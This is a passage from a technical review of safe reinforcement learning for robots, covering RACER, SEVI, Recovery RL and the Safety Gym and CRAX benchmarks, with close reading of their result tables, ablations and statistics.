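| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 287 ± 35 | 5.87 | 363 ± 56 | 4.23 | 152 ± 31 | 7.67 |
| SAC with a failure penalty | 273 ± 39 | 5.93 | 315 ± 14 | 4.24 | 80 ± 38 | 7.45 |
| Safety critic | 245 ± 34 | 5.91 | 265 ± 86 | 3.99 | 63 ± 68 | 5.12 |
| WCSAC | 253 ± 71 | 2.33 | 445 ± 59 | 3.85 | 14 ± 16 | 0.03 |
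| RACER | 69 ± 4 | 6.81 | 100 ± 9 | 4.59 | 11 ± 12 | 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 ± 17 | 6.10 | 165 ± 29 | 4.60 | 23 ± 19 | 9.49 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 ± 9 | 6.92 | 152 ± 35 | 4.67 | 26 ± 6 | 9.35 |

RACER had about a quarter as many failures as SAC on both kinds of ground and less than a tenth as many on Cheetah. Every method took the same number of steps, so training length can't explain the gap.

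The safety baselines could probably have performed better. The safety critic, which rejects actions it predicts will fail, was designed to learn from unsafe data collected beforehand, but it had none here. WCSAC also uses CVaR, but with a bell-shaped distribution, and its training was unstable. WCSAC's low count on Cheetah means little because the robot barely moved.

RACER also didn't beat every baseline on every task, although the paper's text suggests it did. MPPI, a planner with a learned model, failed only once on Cheetah. The paper lists the same speed and standard deviation for MPPI and RACER on that task, 9.61 ± 1.17, which looks like a copying error. On the driving tasks MPPI did far worse, with about 1,000 failures on flat ground and 2,570 on bumpy ground, both extrapolated from 25,000 steps.

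In the ablations, much of the gain remained without epistemic uncertainty. On flat ground, RACER had 218 fewer failures than SAC. Without epistemic uncertainty it had 165 fewer, which is about three quarters of the improvement. It also kept three quarters of the improvement on bumpy ground and about nine tenths on Cheetah. This version still accounts for the worst outcomes that could occur by chance, as estimated by a critic, and it still starts slowly.

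Adding epistemic uncertainty to the rest of the method nevertheless cut the car's failures by 43% on flat ground and 39% on bumpy ground. On Cheetah, the spread across seeds is too large to tell whether it helped. The ablation removes the whole treatment of epistemic uncertainty, so the benefit could come from the ensemble, from the wide predictions for unfamiliar actions, or from both.

The adaptive limits had a similar effect. Without them, about four fifths of the improvement over SAC remained on both kinds of ground, and the extra failures came early in training. The components overlap because starting slowly reduces the car's need for accurate uncertainty estimates, and vice versa. These shares therefore don't measure each component's separate contribution.

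*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) isolates the role of epistemic uncertainty in a much smaller driving task. The shortest route to the target crosses a hazardous cell that the agent has observed only *k* times. Two agents use the same CVaR objective. One relies on the single crash probability that best fits the data, which is zero if no crash has occurred, so it takes the shortcut. The other considers a set of plausible probabilities and takes a longer route. Once there is enough data to reveal the true crash probability, both agents avoid the shortcut.

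In this task, epistemic uncertainty makes a difference only while data on the hazard are scarce. RACER's simulated car had dozens of rollovers to learn from, which may be why the rest of the method achieved so much without epistemic uncertainty. Decisions made while data are scarce would matter most on a machine that can't survive its first crash.

### Two failures against four

The hardware test used a tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course. The baseline was *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a system that uses a version of SAC to learn to drive a similar car without human intervention.

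| | Failures | Failures above 2 m/s | Lap time (s) | Speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-based system | 4 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.92 |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.32 |

The introduction to the RACER paper says the method cut failures "by more than half", but a drop from four to two is exactly half. More importantly, the counts are too small to establish a failure rate. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, RACER would have at most two of the six failures about 34% of the time, and the other system would have both of the fast failures 25% of the time.

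The result agrees with the simulations and with RACER's design. RACER starts with a low speed limit, so its early mistakes happen at low speed. But this test alone couldn't show that RACER makes a real car safer.

### Why the cautious car ended up faster

Caution usually reduces performance, as it did for Kahn and colleagues' drone, but RACER's final policy was faster than SAC's in all three simulated tasks, by 16% on flat ground, 9% on bumpy ground and 25% on Cheetah. The real car was 14% faster.

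Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a crash is an extreme outlier that is hard for a network to fit, so an agent that crashes less often can use more of its network's capacity to predict ordinary driving and get good estimates sooner. They add that SAC's critic minimizes squared error, which gives outliers a large influence. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

The difference in critics could also explain the results. RACER's critics predict distributions, and such critics often learn more useful features whether or not the agent is cautious, so the comparison with SAC can't separate this effect from that of caution. But moderate caution does seem to have helped. When Stachowicz and Levine varied α and kept the rest of RACER the same, the car was faster and had far fewer failures at α around 0.9 than at α = 0, where it simply maximizes the mean. At 0.95 and above, its speed dropped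 dramatically.

The adaptive limits probably don't explain the extra speed, because the car was slightly faster without them on both kinds of ground. Removing epistemic uncertainty lowered the final speed from 6.81 to 6.10 m/s on flat ground but made almost no difference on bumpy ground. The extra speed most likely comes from accounting for rare bad outcomes, which both ablations still do.

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) provides some independent evidence that crashes are hard for critics to learn. The study used a tenth-scale car that can back away from a wall and continue within seconds. Conventional training ends the episode at a collision, so the true value drops almost to zero just before impact. In simulation, the learned critic flattened this drop, so it was least accurate near collisions, where a racing car most needs precision.

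Honda and colleagues then counted the driving after a recovery in the critic's estimates, discounted for the lost time. The drop became much smaller, and the critic's estimates followed it more closely. On the real track, the car averaged 2.00 m/s, compared with 1.36 m/s under conventional training, based on one training run of each method. In simulation, it spent 10–22% of its training time recovering from collisions, down from 22–39%.

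This supports the idea that crashes distort a critic's estimates, but the remedy is almost the opposite of RACER's. RACER gives the worst outcomes more weight, while ReBound makes a collision count for less. Both cars became faster and crashed less. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. When Honda and colleagues applied their change to SAC, performance improved on two simulated courses and fell on a third. The extra speed in both cases may come from a better critic, and caution may be only one way to improve a critic.

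### When slow is safe

RACER requires the designer to know in advance which actions are cautious. Low speed is a good choice for a small car on open ground, but a bad one for a car merging onto a highway or an aircraft that stalls when it flies too slowly. Some of the safety that might seem to come from a learned estimate of uncertainty therefore comes from the designer's knowledge.

Early failures must also be tolerable. RACER still rolled the simulated car 69 times on flat ground, which would be far too many for a vehicle with passengers. Stachowicz and Levine say they aim to reduce failures rather than eliminate them, and that a full-scale self-driving system would need a true safety constraint. ReBound assumes that the car can recover from every collision.

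The agent must also be able to learn something about fast driving from its failures while driving slowly. At low speed, a car goes roughly where its wheels point. Honda and colleagues note that near the limit of grip, its behaviour depends mainly on sliding tyres and delayed controls. Raising the speed limit gradually helps because the car approaches the limit of grip in small steps, but if the tyres lose grip abruptly, the agent may get no warning from driving just below that point.

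*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle, which can't safely learn by crashing. A model trained on recorded driving predicts where the vehicle will go and how far it may stray from that path. At each moment of a possible plan, the planner evaluates nine plausible positions, headings and speeds, and scores that moment by the worst one. The vehicle therefore slows down in a narrow gap, where straying could put a wheel into a hazard, and speeds up in the open.

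Gibson and colleagues found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune, because large uncertainty is unavoidable at high speed and harmless when there is nothing to hit. Their planner replaced many of the hand-written speed limits in an earlier version, and they report that it drove faster and more safely. But the uncertainty the planner predicts is almost entirely aleatoric, so it can slow the vehicle near a mapped hazard without indicating whether the ground is unlike anything in the training data.

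## A robot arm that hands control to a fallback policy

In many tasks, a robot can't avoid harm simply by moving slowly. An arm that pushes a USB plug into a socket can damage the motherboard at any speed if it presses in the wrong place. Another approach is to check each action just before the robot carries it out, and to let a more cautious policy take over if the action looks dangerous. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested this on a real arm. The arm had about half as many unsafe events during training when either epistemic uncertainty or estimated risk could trigger the handover as when only estimated risk could.

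### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

To check an action, the robot needs a safety critic, a network that predicts future harm from taking a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with a recursive equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here *c* is 1 if state *s* is a violation and 0 otherwise, *s′* is the next state, and *a′* is the action the policy takes there. The risk is 1 in a violating state. In any other state, it is the average risk at the next step multiplied by a discount γ below 1. Training repeatedly moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side, so information about a violation spreads backwards to the actions that led to it.

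The critic discounts future violations, so a risk threshold of 0.3 doesn't correspond to a 30% chance of a violation. If a violation is certain to happen in *k* steps, the risk is γᵏ, so the discount determines how early the risk crosses the threshold. With γ = 0.8, the risk from a certain violation is above 0.3 when the violation is five steps away (0.33) but not when it is six steps away (0.26).

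SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, first trains the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and then uses it to filter actions in a new task. The agent samples several actions and discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk. The critic learns from the behaviour of the filtered policy, because even a careful action gets a high risk estimate if reckless ones usually follow it. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of episodes with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same algorithm without a safety critic.

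*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a separate fallback policy. The task policy is trained to earn reward, and the recovery policy is trained only to reduce the estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy then learns as if its proposal had led to the result. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed the task, because it couldn't connect its proposals with their consequences.

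Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times as high, with three runs per method. The methods that used a safety critic all received the same recorded data, which on the surgical robot included 649 unsafe steps out of 6,000. But Recovery RL didn't clearly reduce harm during training on Zhang and colleagues' cart-and-pole task.

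### Missed warnings and failed rescues

A violation can happen because the critic didn't detect the danger or because the fallback policy couldn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the fallback policy was already in control when a violation occurred. On the surgical robot, it never was, so the critic had missed every violation. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, the fallback policy was in control for more than 95% of violations. Some of these could still be due to the critic, because the count includes cases where it detected the danger too late for the fallback policy to help.

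*SafeExplorer* (2026) tested the fallback policy by replaying it from every state in which a trained agent had handed it control. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable fallback, 91.3% of the rescues succeeded, compared with 70.4% for a version without the component that takes successful rescues into account during training. That component steered the main policy towards states where the weak fallback worked. On two robots with reliable fallbacks, the component made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result suggests that an agent can partly compensate for a poor fallback by staying where it works.

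Missed warnings are harder to fix because the critic's estimate may be wrong where it had little training data. A low threshold can't prevent an accident if the estimate is wrongly close to zero. SQRL's proof assumes that the critic is correct and that its training data cover everything the agent meets later. Srinivasan and colleagues left unfamiliar states and actions to future work. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proved a limit on the probability of failure, but failures occurred in its experiments even with the threshold set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

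### One network for the risk and the evidence behind it

SEVI's critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports it. Its input consists of images from two cameras, readings from the arm and the proposed action. An ordinary critic would output one number, but this one outputs four: *m*, ν, α and β. The logistic function turns *m* into the predicted risk. The other three give the epistemic uncertainty:

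$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha-1)} .$$

The formula comes from Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*. They interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations", the number of measurements that would justify the network's confidence in *m*. The ratio β/(α − 1) is the estimated variance of the noise (aleatoric uncertainty). Dividing it by ν gives the uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as ν grows, just as an average becomes more precise with more measurements.

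No one tells the network how many virtual observations to report. It learns all four outputs by minimizing

$$-\log p(z \mid m,\nu,\alpha,\beta) + \lambda\,|z-m|\,(2\nu+\alpha),$$

where *z* is the right-hand side of the recursive risk equation, converted to the same scale as *m*. The first term rewards predictions that fit the data. The second penalizes high evidence when the prediction is wrong, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

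The fallback policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold:

$$Q_{\text{risk}} \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} \ge \tau_{\text{epi}} .$$

For the USB task, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the critic predicts *m* = −2, a risk of 0.12, with α = 2 and β = 0.9. With ten virtual observations, the uncertainty is 0.09 and the arm carries out the action. With one, the fallback policy takes over because the uncertainty is 0.9, which is above the threshold.

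This rule differs from adding a standard deviation to the estimated risk. In the second case, the standard deviation is 0.95, and adding it to *m* raises the risk only from 12% to 26%, still far below 0.65. SEVI's rule rejects the action anyway, because poor evidence is enough to trigger an intervention, however low the predicted risk.

Shithil and Liu trained the fallback policy beforehand on demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures. The policy's reward is the negative of the predicted risk, and its training keeps it close to the demonstrated movements. The rule doesn't check the fallback policy's actions, and the reward doesn't include uncertainty. If the arm starts from a position unlike any in the demonstrations, the fallback policy's action may therefore be as unreliable as the one it replaces.

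### Fifteen unsafe events instead of thirty-two

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and one real one. In Block Plucking, an arm had to remove the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one. In Transport Nut, it had to place a square nut on a peg. The real arm had to pick up a USB plug and insert it without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of the motherboard. They trained each method with five seeds on each simulated task and in three three-hour runs on the real arm.

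The table shows the average number of unsafe events during a training run, followed by the final policy's success rate. A continuous failure counts as one event, however many steps it lasts.

| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERL, no safety mechanism | 270 ± 7 (67%) | 450 ± 11 (52%) | 56 ± 7 (71%) |
| SAC with a cost penalty | 281 ± 3 (71%) | 410 ± 7 (55%) | 37 ± 6 (70%) |
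| SQRL-style critic with fallback | 220 ± 5 (75%) | 358 ± 5 (61%) | 35 ± 3 (68%) |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 234 ± 5 (77%) | 360 ± 7 (63%) | 32 ± 5 (66%) |
| SEVI | 154 ± 3 (81%) | 310 ± 5 (67%) | 15 ± 4 (83%) |

The last three rows are the most informative because all three methods used the same fallback policy, task-learning algorithm and amount of training. They differed only in the critic and the rule for handing over control, so a better fallback can't explain SEVI's advantage. The baseline differs from SQRL as published, which has no separate fallback policy, and is closer to Recovery RL with a fixed recovery policy.

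The evidential critic gave no clear benefit when the rule ignored its uncertainty. That version had slightly more unsafe events than the SQRL-style critic in simulation and slightly fewer on the real arm. Adding uncertainty to the rule cut unsafe events by 34% on Block Plucking, 14% on Transport Nut and 53% on USB insertion. There were only three runs, but the drop from 32 to 15 unsafe events on USB insertion is more than three times either standard deviation.

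SEVI uses SERL to learn the task, so the SERL row shows the results without a critic or fallback. On USB insertion, SEVI had 41 fewer unsafe events than SERL, and the version without uncertainty had 24 fewer, or 59% of the improvement. That share was 64% on Transport Nut and 31% on Block Plucking. In RACER's driving tests, about three quarters of the improvement remained without epistemic uncertainty, so uncertainty accounted for a larger share of the improvement in SEVI than in RACER.

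Safety did not hinder learning. In one representative run on the real arm, SEVI reached 84% success after 175 minutes and took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds for the SQRL-style method. The fallback policy took over less often as training went on. Shithil and Liu attribute this to the task policy improving and proposing fewer actions that the rule rejected.

### Risk alone, uncertainty alone, or both

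Shithil and Liu also tested a version that used only the uncertainty threshold. Across the three tasks, the combined rule had 31.1% fewer unsafe events than this version and 23.5% fewer than the version that used only risk. The averages in the table add up to 479 events for the combined rule and 626 for risk alone, which implies about 695 for uncertainty alone. Uncertainty was therefore the less useful signal on its own. This makes sense because a rule that uses only uncertainty would let the arm continue in a familiar position where it has failed many times.

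The combined rule helped with both types of rescue that Shithil and Liu tested on the real arm. In one, the arm backed away after hitting something, and in the other it freed itself after getting stuck. Adding uncertainty to the rule cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 in the first case and from 33 to 15 in the second. The success rate rose from 64% to 82% in the first and to 83% in the second.

In this test, the thresholds stayed the same, so adding the uncertainty condition made the rule intervene in more situations. Lowering the risk threshold would also make the fallback policy take over more often, and might prevent some of the same accidents. Kahn and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for their drone by replacing its uncertainty estimates with constants. For SEVI, the equivalent control would be a risk-only rule tuned to intervene as often as the combined one.

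A separate test of the critics makes this control more important. Shithil and Liu recorded whether each critic raised an alarm at any point in a trajectory. They used familiar conditions and shifted ones, with new objects and rearranged cables around the socket. For USB insertion, the results were:

| Critic | Unsafe caught, familiar | Safe passed, familiar | Unsafe caught, shifted | Safe passed, shifted |
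| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQRL-style | 58% | 81% | 51% | 65% |
| Dropout | 67% | 79% | 40% | 77% |
| Ensemble of five | 82% | 75% | 43% | 85% |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 52% | 80% | 54% | 64% |
| SEVI | 82% | 86% | 57% | 91% |

Under shifted conditions, the share of safe trajectories that passed without an alarm was 64% without uncertainty and 91% with it. The two versions must also have differed in something else, such as the risk threshold, because with the same critic and threshold, a second reason to raise an alarm can only add false alarms. This table therefore doesn't isolate the value of uncertainty.

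### Good calibration, but many missed failures

Shithil and Liu compared the quality of the uncertainty estimates on the USB task with two common alternatives, an ensemble of five critics and dropout with ten passes through a single network. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision also measures ranking but gives more weight to false alarms. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

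| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, familiar | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average precision, familiar | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Calibration error, familiar | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Brier score, familiar | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| AUROC, shifted | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average precision, shifted | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Calibration error, shifted | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
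| Brier score, shifted | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

SEVI did best on every measure. Its advantage over the ensemble was small in AUROC and large in calibration. Calibration error and the Brier score evaluate probabilities, but the handover rule compares a variance with a threshold, so good scores on those two measures don't show that a variance of 0.45 is the right point to intervene.

On the USB task, SEVI caught 82% of unsafe trajectories in familiar conditions but only 57% under shifted ones, which was still the highest share of any critic. On Transport Nut, it caught 48% under shifted conditions, while dropout caught 55% but raised far more false alarms.

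SEVI missed these failures even though the change in conditions was large. Shithil and Liu measured how far the critic's internal representation of each trajectory was from the familiar ones. The average distance was about 1.2 for familiar trajectories and above 8.5 for shifted ones. Yet 91% of the safe shifted trajectories raised no alarm, so the uncertainty must have stayed below its threshold throughout them. This kept false alarms low, but it shows SEVI's uncertainty can remain low in conditions very unlike its training data. The count of 15 unsafe events doesn't include failures under shifted conditions, because Shithil and Liu tested those conditions separately from online training.

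SEVI, the evidential method, uses a single network partly for speed. On the real arm, it took 2.6 milliseconds to check an action, while the ensemble took 8.2. But this arm acts only ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per action, so the ensemble would have been fast enough too. None of the training experiments used an ensemble to decide when to hand over control. We therefore don't know whether SEVI prevents more accidents than an ensemble, only that it predicted them better in the separate test.

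### What the evidence measures

SEVI's uncertainty should fall as the critic sees more data. To check this, Shithil and Liu collected failures in which the arm got stuck between two ports. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 of these trajectories and tested them on 50 others from the same place. Uncertainty fell consistently with more training data, which is encouraging but doesn't show that uncertainty is high where there is no data. Amini and colleagues acknowledged in a reply to reviewers that their method doesn't guarantee this.

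A deeper problem with the formula is that the data don't determine ν, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. The term that measures fit depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so the network can change both and fit the data equally well as long as that value stays the same. For example, with α = 2, the pairs ν = 10, β = 0.91 and ν = 0.1, β = 0.091 give exactly the same fit. But the epistemic uncertainty is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.91 for the second, which are on opposite sides of SEVI's threshold for the USB task.

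The penalty on errors and how training proceeds therefore determine which pair the network learns. Meinert and colleagues found that ν fell fastest where the network's early predictions were worst, so the "epistemic" uncertainty mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the data. This often gives sensible results, because networks tend to learn sparse regions slowly. But noise also causes large errors, so the estimate can include aleatoric uncertainty. A contact with unpredictable results could trigger SEVI's fallback policy even if it had appeared thousands of times in the critic's training data.

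Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about evidential methods that classify inputs, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They proved that many of these methods fit a target that doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the uncertainty doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. They argue that such methods work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and do well in practice despite measuring uncertainty poorly. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) repeats the concern that evidential uncertainty may not vanish with more data.

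SEVI can still work without a faithful measure of uncertainty. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude that these methods do not represent it faithfully, but note that many applications only require the estimates to rank cases correctly. SEVI needs slightly more than correct ranking. Its thresholds stay fixed during training, so the estimates must also keep roughly the same meaning as the task policy changes and takes the arm to new positions.

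### What the arm needed beforehand

The 15 unsafe events per run don't include failures before online training. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful trajectories and 50 failed ones to set the thresholds for each task. Those 50 failures outnumber the 41 unsafe events that SEVI avoided in one run on the real arm compared with SERL, so someone who trains an arm only once might not reduce the total number of failures. But all three runs used the same thresholds, and a person supervising a deliberate failure can make it gentler than an accident.

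The fallback policy needed 200 human demonstrations on the real arm and 150 for each simulated task. The task policy needed another 50 successful demonstrations. On the real arm, people also had to label failures by marking the first unsafe moment in each trajectory. A critic trained on these labels learns only about the kinds of failure that people recognized and recorded.

The thresholds seem fairly robust. Changing both by 20% altered the final success rate by less than 8% on Block Plucking, 9% on Transport Nut and 5% on USB insertion. Shithil and Liu don't report how this affected the number of unsafe events, which matters more for a safety mechanism.

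According to the paper, SEVI offers no formal guarantee of zero violations, because both the critic and the fallback policy learn from limited data. SEVI had fifteen unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, compared with about one every three minutes for SERL.

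## How benchmarks and baselines test a safety claim

Many researchers in this field design their own tasks, as Shithil and Liu did for SEVI, which makes results hard to compare across papers. For example, SEVI's 15 unsafe events at a USB socket and RACER's 69 rollovers on flat ground are different kinds of events on different machines. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with fixed measures of unsafe behavior and published baselines, so researchers can test new methods under the same conditions as old ones. Even on a benchmark, a badly tuned baseline or a few lucky training runs can make a method look safer than it is.

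### Safety Gym and its baselines

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first standard set of environments for safe reinforcement learning, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), which proposed the EMCC measure of long unsafe runs. OpenAI wanted algorithms that are safe while they learn, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, also proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem.

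Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that the suite had 18 environments, combining three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robot earns reward for progress towards reaching a goal, pressing the right button or pushing a block. It incurs a cost when it breaks a safety rule, for example by running into clutter.

There were three kinds of baseline. The first kind is the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, which improve a policy in small steps and ignore cost, so they show roughly how much reward an agent can get when safety is not a constraint. The second kind adds an adjustable penalty on cost to PPO or TRPO. The third is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which searches near the current policy for the best one whose estimated cost is within the budget.

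Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning* reported that existing algorithms easily solved the simplest environments, but that the hardest were too difficult for them. Ray and colleagues concluded that there was "a need for stronger and/or better-tuned algorithms", as quoted in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Later results on tuning suggest that better tuning is at least as important as stronger algorithms.

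The survey describes CPO as the first general-purpose method to guarantee that each policy update is safe. In practice, CPO has to estimate the new policy's cost from limited data, so the guarantee can fail. In one set of tests discussed below, its average cost during training exceeded the budget on five of six tasks.

### Why the Lagrangian baseline breaks its budget

The adjustable penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It acts as a price for each unit of cost:

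$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected reward and cost, $d$ is the cost budget, $\hat J_c$ is the cost measured in the latest episodes, and $\eta$ sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when $\hat J_c$ is above $d$ and falls when it is below.

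The agent therefore has to exceed the budget before the Lagrange multiplier rises. Suppose the budget is 25, the multiplier starts at 0, and the policy stays within the budget only once the multiplier reaches 3. With η = 0.01, a policy with a cost of 125 raises the multiplier by 1 at each update, so reaching 3 takes three updates at that cost. More generally, the measured costs must exceed the budget by a total of at least 3/η, or 300 in this case, before the multiplier is high enough.

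A larger η reduces the excess cost needed to raise the penalty weight, but makes the weight unstable. With η = 0.1, a single update at a cost of 125 raises the weight to 10, more than three times what is needed. The agent may then give up most of its reward to avoid cost. Even if its cost drops to zero, the weight falls by only 2.5 per update, and if it falls too far, the violations return.

One common remedy for overshoot is to start with a higher penalty, which protects the agent early on but may keep it from learning the task. Another, PID control, also adjusts the penalty according to the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, so it can react before the excess has built up. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, PID control reduced overshoot during training on every task where either version went over budget.

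### From Safety-Gymnasium to CRAX

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) succeeded Safety Gym. Its tasks include navigating among hazards and running below a speed limit, and it comes with SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms. The paper compares SafePO with older implementations of the same algorithms. For CPO, the ratio of average reward to average cost was 0.56 in SafePO, 0.27 in the code released with Safety Gym, and 0.17 in a third library. SafePO's developers had an interest in it scoring well, but a threefold difference between versions of one algorithm is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new methods. A claim that a new method outperforms CPO therefore means little unless the paper names the CPO implementation it used.

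CRAX, a 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. At its fastest, it simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium on three matching tasks. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. This speed made it practical to train every algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

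The benchmark has eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels. In three tasks, a ball-shaped robot moves to goals, circles a point or pushes a block while avoiding hazards. A humanoid has to run below a speed limit in one task and crouch under a low ceiling in another. A two-legged walker must not step on hazards, a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, and a robot arm must reach a target without touching forbidden areas. The cost budget is 25 per episode for all tasks and levels.

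The table summarizes the final policies over all 24 combinations of task and level. A policy wins if it has the highest reward among policies with a cost below 25.

| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Wins | Within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | adjustable price | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | adjustable price with PID control | 1 | 79% |
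| PPOSauté | tells the agent how much budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty while over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | limits cost within each small policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

No method was best everywhere. PPOLag, the plain Lagrangian method, was within the budget most often but rarely had the highest reward. P3O, the fast learner described earlier, had the highest reward most often but also tended to overshoot the budget most during training. A researcher who wanted a weak baseline could compare a new method's reward only with PPOLag's, or its safety during training only with P3O's.

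On the easiest speed-limit task, FOCOPS and PPOLag both stayed within the budget, but FOCOPS had a reward of 228 and PPOLag had 2,443. FOCOPS had barely learned to run, so its low cost is not much of an achievement. The wins also depend on a sharp cost cutoff. On the easiest version of the goal task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPOLag had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPOLag won because its cost was 0.2 lower, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

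None of these algorithms uses an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. CRAX therefore provides strong baselines for uncertainty-based methods but doesn't yet test any.

### How many seeds are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently because their random seeds differ. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task. They then calculated how far the 95% confidence interval extended on either side of the average final reward and cost, as a percentage of each average.

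The interval was about ±90% with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and further seeds helped much less. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest, where some runs never learned a useful policy. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be misleading. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher could not have told from those three runs that the next 17 would vary more.

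Five seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting large effects, such as one method having half the cost of another, but too few to establish a difference of 5% or 10% on most tasks. The exact percentages apply to CRAX and its algorithms, but many papers on safe exploration use five seeds and report differences this small.

### USC: caution where the critic is unsure

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* made a safety critic cautious by training it to overestimate cost. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this raises the predicted cost almost everywhere, so the policy can no longer use it to distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. Their method, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is designed to overestimate cost mainly where the critic is uncertain.

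To measure uncertainty, USC calculates the gradient *g* of the predicted cost with respect to the critic's parameters. This describes how the prediction would change if the parameters changed slightly. It then compares the gradient with those of all the samples in the current training batch:

$$u = g^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i} g_i\,g_i^{\top} + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g .$$

If many samples in the batch have similar gradients, together they determine the prediction well, and *u* is close to 0. If a sample is unlike the others, *u* is close to 1. The weight *w* is log(1 + *u*), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average, so it ranges from 0 to about 1.39. The critic then minimizes

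$$\tfrac12\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\,w\,\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')} - z(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term moves the prediction $Q_C$ towards *y*, the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The second compares the action *a* that the agent took with random alternatives *a′*, where *z* is the prediction rescaled by the batch's mean and standard deviation. Bethell and colleagues say this term raises the predicted cost of the alternatives. As printed, however, it has the opposite sign, so minimizing it lowers the predicted cost of the alternatives and raises that of the action taken. This may be a misprint that doesn't affect the experiments.

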